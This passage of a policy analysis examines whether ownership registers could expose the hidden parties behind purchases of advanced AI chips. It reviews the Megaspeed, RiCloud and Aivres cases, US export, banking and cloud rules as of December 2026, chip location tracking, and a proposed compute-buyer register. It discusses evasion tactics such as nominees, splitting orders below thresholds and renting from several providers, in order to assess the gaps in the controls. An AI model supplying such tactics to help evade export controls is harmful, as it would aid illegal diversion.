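Part of the financing did appear in another kind of record. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment to Apex, a Singapore company belonging to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, in an agreement dated 18 June 2024. Nine days later, Speedmatrix received servers worth $25.4 million, according to import records reported by The New York Times. Culper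 Research, an investment firm that stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, has alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's purchases on a much larger scale. The pledge alone doesn't prove this allegation or show that any chips went to China.

Alibaba could also have been a lawful customer. Thairath Online notes that US rules allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese firms if the chips were outside China. The New York Times adds that this can be unlawful if the company operating the chips is acting on a Chinese company's behalf. So even if officials had known all of Megaspeed's owners, they would still have had to work out for whom it was operating the chips.

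The scale of Megaspeed's buying raised suspicion. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after monitoring possible diversion, and an official who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre that September found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to The New York Times. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that it did not say a diversion took place.

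### Chinese-owned companies in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) reported that two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces smuggling through public data, examined corporate filings and other ownership records for the investigation. The purchases appear to have been lawful.

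One of the companies is RiCloud AI, a data-centre business in San Jose. ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), a retelling of the CBS report, identifies RiCloud's parent as Yuxing InfoTech, a Hong Kong-listed company headquartered in Shenzhen. Nvidia's public filings classify the transactions as sales to a US company. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

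A register of beneficial owners might have been less informative here than the filings CBS used. A beneficial owner must be an individual, so a report under the US rules before the 2025 exemption would have listed people and could have left out Yuxing. To see the link to Yuxing, a reader would have needed to recognise a name such as Cong Yu, its chief executive and co-owner. RiCloud apparently began after the exemption, so if it is an American company, it never had to file such a report.

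Knowing the parent company also doesn't reveal who uses the servers. RiCloud signed a $120 million agreement to lease 300 of them to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer whose net income in 2025 was $609,000. Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, also became the importer's chairman, according to CBS. Director records could have revealed that link, but neither they nor an ownership register would have shown who planned to use the servers.

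Aivres, the other company, builds servers that contain Nvidia chips. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, and changed its name after the US government restricted exports to Inspur group companies in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list of restricted companies. Legal experts told The New York Times that it could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. A New York Times analysis cited by ChinaTechNews.com found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Its customers included Megaspeed.

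CBS News returned to the subject on 4 December with *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), which reports that the Chinese government owns part of one of Nvidia's "core strategic partners" in Southeast Asia.

Identifying the owner would have made little difference in any of these cases unless a rule attached a consequence to ownership. If the law had barred sales to every subsidiary of a Chinese company, a good ownership record would have been enough to stop Nvidia's sales to RiCloud and Aivres. When the law depends on where the buyer is based, the same record may give a compliance officer a reason to worry but no clear duty to refuse the order.

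### Results of the test

| Buyer | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of case | Would a perfect register have exposed the hidden party before delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Allegation | Open owner, false end user | No |
| Hao Global | Guilty plea | Open owner, false end user | No |
| Earthmade Computer | Allegation | Genuine company acting as intermediary | No |
| Super Micro's "Company-1" | One guilty plea, otherwise allegation | Probably a genuine company acting as intermediary | Probably not |
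| Megaspeed | Investigation and press findings, no charges | Possibly a concealed owner | Only if Tan is a nominee |
| RiCloud AI | Press finding | Lawful domestic purchase, then rental | No: its parent was already public, and its customers would not appear |
| Aivres | Press finding | Lawful domestic purchase, then resale | No: its parent was already known, and its customers would not appear |

Some buyers fit more than one category. Earthmade and Company-1 allegedly gave false end users as well as acting as intermediaries.

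In the four criminal cases in the table, which by Faisal's count involve about $974 million of diverted hardware, the accused mostly seem to have had no need to hide who owned the buyer, because lying about the goods or their destination was enough. A false end-user statement is also easier to produce than a hidden owner, which requires a nominee they can trust.

Two of the seven failures in the table are not independent, because they come from one chain of sales in which Aivres supplied Megaspeed. The result also reflects the rules of the time. If sellers became much better at checking where servers end up, buyers hiding their identity would have more reason to secretly own a company that used its servers at the declared address on their behalf. Ownership records would then matter more than they have so far.

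### Cases that nobody detected

These are the cases somebody noticed, and there is no reason to think they are typical. The Commerce and Justice Departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Experts cited by The New York Times estimate that smugglers have moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. Janford's 400 chips are a tiny part of that total.

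Investigators' methods probably make hidden owners look rarer than they are. An inspector who counts servers will catch a company that has moved them, but not one that keeps them where it promised and runs them for a secret owner. A perfect register would expose that owner, so the table may understate what perfect data could do. This matters less for real registers, because a buyer careful enough to avoid inspectors would probably also file a plausible nominee's name.

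Successful checks are also missing from the known cases, and nobody knows how often they happen. If a distributor looks up a customer, finds a worrying owner and refuses the order, there is no diversion to prosecute and usually nothing for a newspaper to report.

The criminal cases also over-represent buyers within reach of American police. Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade all operated in the United States, and the people accused of running them lived there. A front company with a foreign owner and foreign staff is harder to prosecute. EconoTimes reports that Chang, the Super Micro defendant who has not appeared in court, lives in Taiwan.

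Press investigations have the opposite bias. Reporters can read company filings but can't search a warehouse or demand bank statements, so they tend to find stories about ownership. That may be why the companies in the CBS reports stand out for their owners, while those in the indictments stand out for their false paperwork.

### Registers after the first lead

Supporters of registers can object that this is the wrong test, because few people expect a register to expose a front buyer on its own. A register may be most useful after a tip, a strange payment or a failed inspection, when an investigator has one company's name and wants to find others owned by the same person.

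The Megaspeed case gives this reply some support. Starting from one name, Liang used Singapore's company records to find that Swiftdata held all 10 million Megaspeed shares, that Tan was the only director of both companies, and that they shared a company secretary. The Straits Times traced Tan's business history back to 1996 and found that most of his companies had closed but three, including Megaspeed, were still live. Cheong reports that Kang Kai, who left Megaspeed's board in December 2023, still appears in the filings of its foreign subsidiaries. The November 2026 additions to the Entity List include Swiftdata and Speedmatrix as well as Megaspeed, and an official drawing up such a list needs to know which companies are linked.

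Ownership records help most when the owner of a restricted company forms a new one, because a search by owner could find the connection before the first delivery, even though a search for the new company's name would find nothing. An investigation that starts after one delivery can still stop the next. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to The New York Times, and most of that year came after the inspector had seen the unopened boxes.

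But in Megaspeed's case, officials lacked proof of where the chips went more than they lacked the names of affiliated companies. Three people familiar with the 2024 inspection told The New York Times that officials suspected diversion to China but had no conclusive evidence. The most suggestive corporate link, between Speedmatrix and Apex, came from the record of pledged assets. A search for companies with a common owner would not have found it, because the two had different owners.

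Linking companies also depends on being able to search registers in several countries by person. Cheong and Liang count seven Megaspeed subsidiaries in five foreign markets, and one former owner was in the British Virgin Islands. Registers must also keep old entries. Prosecutors date Earthmade's alleged exports to 2023 and 2024 but did not obtain an indictment until September 2026, by which time FinCEN was planning to delete most of the ownership reports that American companies had filed during that period.

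The objection is therefore right about investigations already under way, especially those of repeat buyers. But it doesn't show that a seller can find out who will receive the chips by looking up a new customer like Hao Global.

### Rich individuals and criminal groups

None of the known cases involves a rich individual or a criminal group secretly building up compute, so the table may be a poor guide to either. The customers in China wanted hardware that American law did not allow there. Once they had paid and taken delivery, they had no further use for the front company that bought it.

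A billionaire who wanted a private AI project outside a treaty's monitoring would, by contrast, need the servers to keep running for months or years and would probably hold them through a company he controlled. The owner and the end user would then be the same person, and a complete and truthful register would name him. It would also name him if he rented computing time through his own company.

His name might not arouse suspicion, though. Export officials look for a link to a restricted country or organisation, and a rich person who owns a hosting company has no such link. If he had split his chips among many companies to stay under a legal limit, investigators would have to search by owner and add up the chips held by all his companies.

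He could also afford good nominees and trusts, but they would expose him to a risk that a reseller's customer avoids. A nominee who legally owns $10 million of servers might sell them and keep the money. To protect himself, the real owner would want a written agreement, a charge over the equipment or control of the bank account. Each of these creates evidence that investigators could find later, even if the register listed only the nominee.

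A criminal group can also keep a nominee loyal by threatening her, so it may need less paperwork. But police may already know some of its members and their relatives, and an ownership entry naming one of them would mean more to a detective than "Greg Lui" or "Alan Hao Hsu" would have meant to a server supplier. In the EU, a seller who suspected that a gang was paying for the servers would also fit the legitimate-interest rules more easily than one concerned only about an unlicensed export.

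## Other ways to identify who is behind a compute purchase

In the known chip cases, payments and deliveries gave investigators more evidence than ownership records did. Banks, exporters, cloud companies and inspectors can each see some of that evidence. The table shows their methods as of early December 2026, along with a register of compute buyers, an idea no government has yet adopted.

| Method | Who gathers the information, and when | What they check | Legal force | Need for ownership records |
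|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer due diligence | A bank, when a company opens its first account | The identity of the owners the company names | In force, but weaker since February 2026 | Low: the company supplies the names |
| The 50% export rule | The exporter, before a sale | Whether restricted parties own half of the buyer | None until at least 10 January 2027 | High |
| Export licence checks | The exporter and the Commerce Department, before shipment | The buyer's ownership, headquarters and intended use | In force, with wider coverage since 19 November 2026 | High |
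| US cloud identification proposal | The cloud company, when a foreign customer opens an account | The customer's identity and beneficial owners | None | Moderate |
| Chip location checks | The exporter or officials, after delivery | Where the chips are | None yet: a bill is before Congress | None |
| Compute register | A government office, before delivery | Owners, end user and site | None | Moderate |

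### Bank checks after the February 2026 order

American banks must ask a new business customer who owns at least 25% of it and who runs it, and then verify the identity of the people it names. LexBlog lists securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms among the other institutions with this duty. The bank can normally rely on the company's own statement of who its owners are. If Calder Hosting were an American company and named Anna Reid as its owner, the bank would check her passport and open the account.

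On 13 February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opens another account. Banks must still do so when the company opens its first account, when facts cast reasonable doubt on the information they already hold, and when their own risk procedures call for it (Orrick, *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements*, 2026). Credit unions received the same relief (NCUA, *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners*, 2026).

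On 17 November FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the regulation. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the proposal would also stop banks from accepting a taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number and confirm that banks may ask about immigration status when other risks justify it. Neither addition addresses nominees. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the February order applies in the meantime.

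Martin Doyle could take advantage of the relief by buying a ten-year-old company whose previous owner had opened its bank account honestly. Under the old rule, opening a second account for the server purchase would have forced the bank to ask about ownership again. Now the bank has to ask only if it notices something odd or its own procedures require it. WilmerHale welcomes the relief because it sees little value in collecting the same information from the same customer again, which is true of a company whose owners haven't changed.

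A dormant company that suddenly receives millions of dollars from an AI developer abroad should look odd to its bank. FDIC (2026) quotes its chairman, Travis Hill, as saying that more flexibility will let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. A good bank might well do that, and it would notice Tarn Research's advance payment. But the chip distributor can't see the bank's files, and the police are unlikely to look at them unless the bank reports its suspicions.

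Foreign payments are harder to follow. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on cross-border transfers much smaller than the existing threshold. The withdrawal doesn't affect a payment of millions, which is well above that threshold, but it might help a buyer who paid in many small amounts avoid identification.

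When FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners in March 2025, it cited these bank checks as a remaining safeguard, but it reduced the checks less than a year later.

### The 50% rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, maintains the Entity List. The list's restrictions traditionally applied only to the listed company, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying until the Bureau listed it too. A rule issued in September 2025 extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) notes that the Bureau modelled the rule on a long-standing Treasury rule for economic sanctions, and that the stakes of different listed parties are added together. If one listed company owned 30% of Calder, the restrictions would apply if another owned 20%, but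 not if it owned 19%.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to the National Law Review. Shortly before the year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule is therefore not in force in December 2026, but it will return in January unless the Bureau extends the suspension again.

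Because of the suspension, the Bureau had to list Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, by name in November. Under the 50% rule, listing Megaspeed alone would have restricted all its majority-owned foreign subsidiaries, including any it set up later.

The 50% rule gives exporters a clear legal reason to refuse an order because of who owns the buyer, but they would have to find the ownership information in registers, company filings or commercial databases. Most ownership registers are also a poor match for the rule, because an entry might name the person at the top of a chain and leave out a company in the middle that is on the list. Even if Tarn were on the list, the rule would not cover Calder, because Tarn owns no part of it.

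### Ownership checks in export licences

Export licensing lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that could still change after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

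The rule also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. This is the strongest US requirement now in force to find out who owns or controls a compute buyer. But the rule does not provide a new source of ownership data, and exporters have no right to search what is left of FinCEN's database.

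Exports to buyers in the five countries need no licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, warns that Chinese entities control some Nvidia customers that appear to be American-owned. An older rule closes part of this gap by requiring a licence for exports to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But both tests refer to a parent company. If Doyle lived in China and owned a California company in his own name, that company would have no parent. The exporter would have to look into Doyle's ownership, but the headquarters tests alone might not require a licence.

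Calder is English, so its address does not trigger the new requirement. If Tarn were a Chinese company, the distributor would need a licence to sell servers that it knew were for Tarn. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the distributor couldn't ignore signs that Calder was a shell company. But the distributor might have no such awareness if the front buyer had a website, staff and a few real customers.

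Smugglers who used Malaysia and Singapore may now move to countries where no licence is needed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the Bureau threatens to impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Such threats may lead Malaysia or Singapore to check buyers more carefully, using ownership records and police powers that an American distributor doesn't have.

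### Identifying cloud customers

For years Tarn could have rented from an ordinary cloud company the computing capacity it was not allowed to buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export.

No government appears to have adopted the know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023. The American ownership register, which they expected to help, no longer covers domestic companies.

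The Commerce Department made a similar proposal in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The Department appears never to have finalized the proposal, so American cloud companies have no general duty to find out who owns their customers.

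The November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go into a foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s.

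If Calder's 320 chips were H100s, they would score about 5 million, so Calder could install them in an English data centre and rent them all to a Chinese version of Tarn without reaching the threshold. Tarn could then rent 700 more from each of several unrelated companies. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked network, but it doesn't appear to add together one customer's rentals from separate providers. The threshold is also 47 times the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a control regime with that limit would need much stricter customer checks.

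The rule deals better with changes after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one.

The rule doesn't cover some renters. It doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, so a Chinese customer could claim to need the chips for one. It probably doesn't cover data centres inside the United States that bought their chips there, since it regulates exports and later transfers abroad. The 2024 proposal would have applied to those data centres. A billionaire from a country that faces no restrictions could also rent any amount, because the new rule is based on links to particular countries.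 Egan and Heim's scheme would have identified him if he rented enough to count as one of the largest customers.

A cloud company has some advantages over a chip seller in checking its customers. It can see how many chips they use, when they use them and where they log in from, and it can cut them off if information they gave turns out to be false. In the EU, as described earlier, its access to ownership registers is uncertain.

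### Location checks and inspections

Chip smuggling is large enough that some policymakers want to track the hardware as well as its buyers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tracking could locate a chip even if a nominee or trust conceals who bought it.

One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A chip 9,000 kilometres away would need at least 60 milliseconds. The chip's holder can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it can't seem nearer unless someone extracts the key and answers from another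 machine.

Inspectors can also visit the site and count the servers, but this can fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the company's own staff counted more than 2,000 non-working replicas. A replica couldn't sign a reply, so inspections and timed messages work better together.

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of chip tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals as possible methods. Their reliability varies greatly. A statement by Calder that its servers are in Manchester is about as reliable as an ownership entry Calder files about itself.

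A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on chips that go to, or move within, a foreign country. The mechanism must show reliably whether someone has diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and doesn't require surprise visits. The objection is sound, because an operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it.

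The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but did not put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked. The company already offers customers software that monitors chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

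By early December, the Chip Security Act had a realistic chance of becoming law. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that Congress might add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Newsroom America named the Act as one of three under consideration. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links Congress's interest to a national security scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says the set contains three bills and describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.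 If these are the same three measures reported in November, the Chip Security Act is among them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not passed this one by 4 December.

Excellent location tracking would catch Calder if the servers left England for Tarn's own building. But if they stayed in Manchester and Tarn's engineers used them over the internet, every location check would show nothing wrong. Only someone who knew who was logging in, who had paid or who owned Calder could find the problem.

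### A register of compute buyers

A government could build a register for this purpose alone. Anyone buying AI servers above a certain size would have to declare who owns the buyer, who will use the servers and where they will be, and the seller could not ship until a government office had accepted the declaration. The idea combines Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for ownership checks on high-risk orders with the chip registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The closest requirement now in force is the November rule's duty to report sales to US-headquartered buyers in the five countries.

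#### Burden

If Calder's declaration cost about $2,600, FinCEN's estimate for a complex ownership report, it would add about 0.03% to a $10 million order. Ten thousand such declarations would cost about $26 million, a tiny fraction of FinCEN's cost estimate for the general register. Buyers might mind the delay more than the cost, especially if the office took weeks to approve an urgent order.

The threshold would have to be low. If only orders of more than 16 chips required a declaration, Doyle could again split his order among 20 companies, and the office couldn't add up the orders unless small buyers also declared their owners. Requiring a declaration for every server would still not affect ordinary small businesses, because a single server with eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices.

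#### Privacy

A compute register would avoid most of the privacy objections that ended public access in the EU, because it would cover few people and would need to be visible only to named officials or to inspectors under a treaty.

Secrecy and security would be harder problems. AI companies would not want competitors to learn how many chips they had ordered. A list of every large cluster, with its address and owner, would also be valuable to spies and thieves. The office would need better protection than most company registrars have, and an agreement to share the data with foreign governments would be hard to negotiate.

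#### Exemptions

Having few filers would not protect the register from exemptions. Its opponents would be a few very large companies with lobbyists, and no bank or police force would depend on it at first. The chip industry has already fought tracking, and the November rule exempts many American buyers from licensing. The government suspended the 50% rule, which also had a narrow purpose, as part of a trade deal.

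An exemption for trusted customers would be especially tempting and dangerous. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, so exempting such partners could have excused one of the buyers that officials most needed to examine. A law could require every buyer to file but let shipments to trusted buyers go ahead without waiting for approval, which would save those buyers time and still keep them on record.

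#### False declarations

Making the declaration a condition of sale would prevent missing entries, because a company that didn't file would get no chips. But Calder could still name Reid as its owner and itself as the end user. In most of the known criminal cases, the accused allegedly gave this kind of false information about who would use the goods.

A small register would, however, let officials investigate each buyer more closely than a general registrar can. Spending 20 hours on each of 10,000 declarations a year would take about 110 full-time staff. Officials could interview Reid, ask for Calder's bank statements and contracts, and visit the site before approving the order. Reid would have to explain where a company with no staff got $10 million. Officials could also call the lender named in a loan agreement, and so catch an invented lender that a bank clerk might miss.

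After delivery, the office could compare the declared site with the chips' signed replies and send inspectors if the two did not match. It could also require large renters to declare themselves, so that Tarn could not avoid the register by using Calder's servers from abroad. The register would miss chips sold before it began unless their holders also had to declare them, and smugglers would not do so even if required.

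The office would still benefit from general ownership registers. A buyer may belong to a holding company in another country, which may belong to a company in a third, and officials need an independent record to compare with the buyer's account. If the chain included a Delaware company, officials could demand its owners' names as a condition of the sale, but they would currently have no federal ownership report to check the names against.
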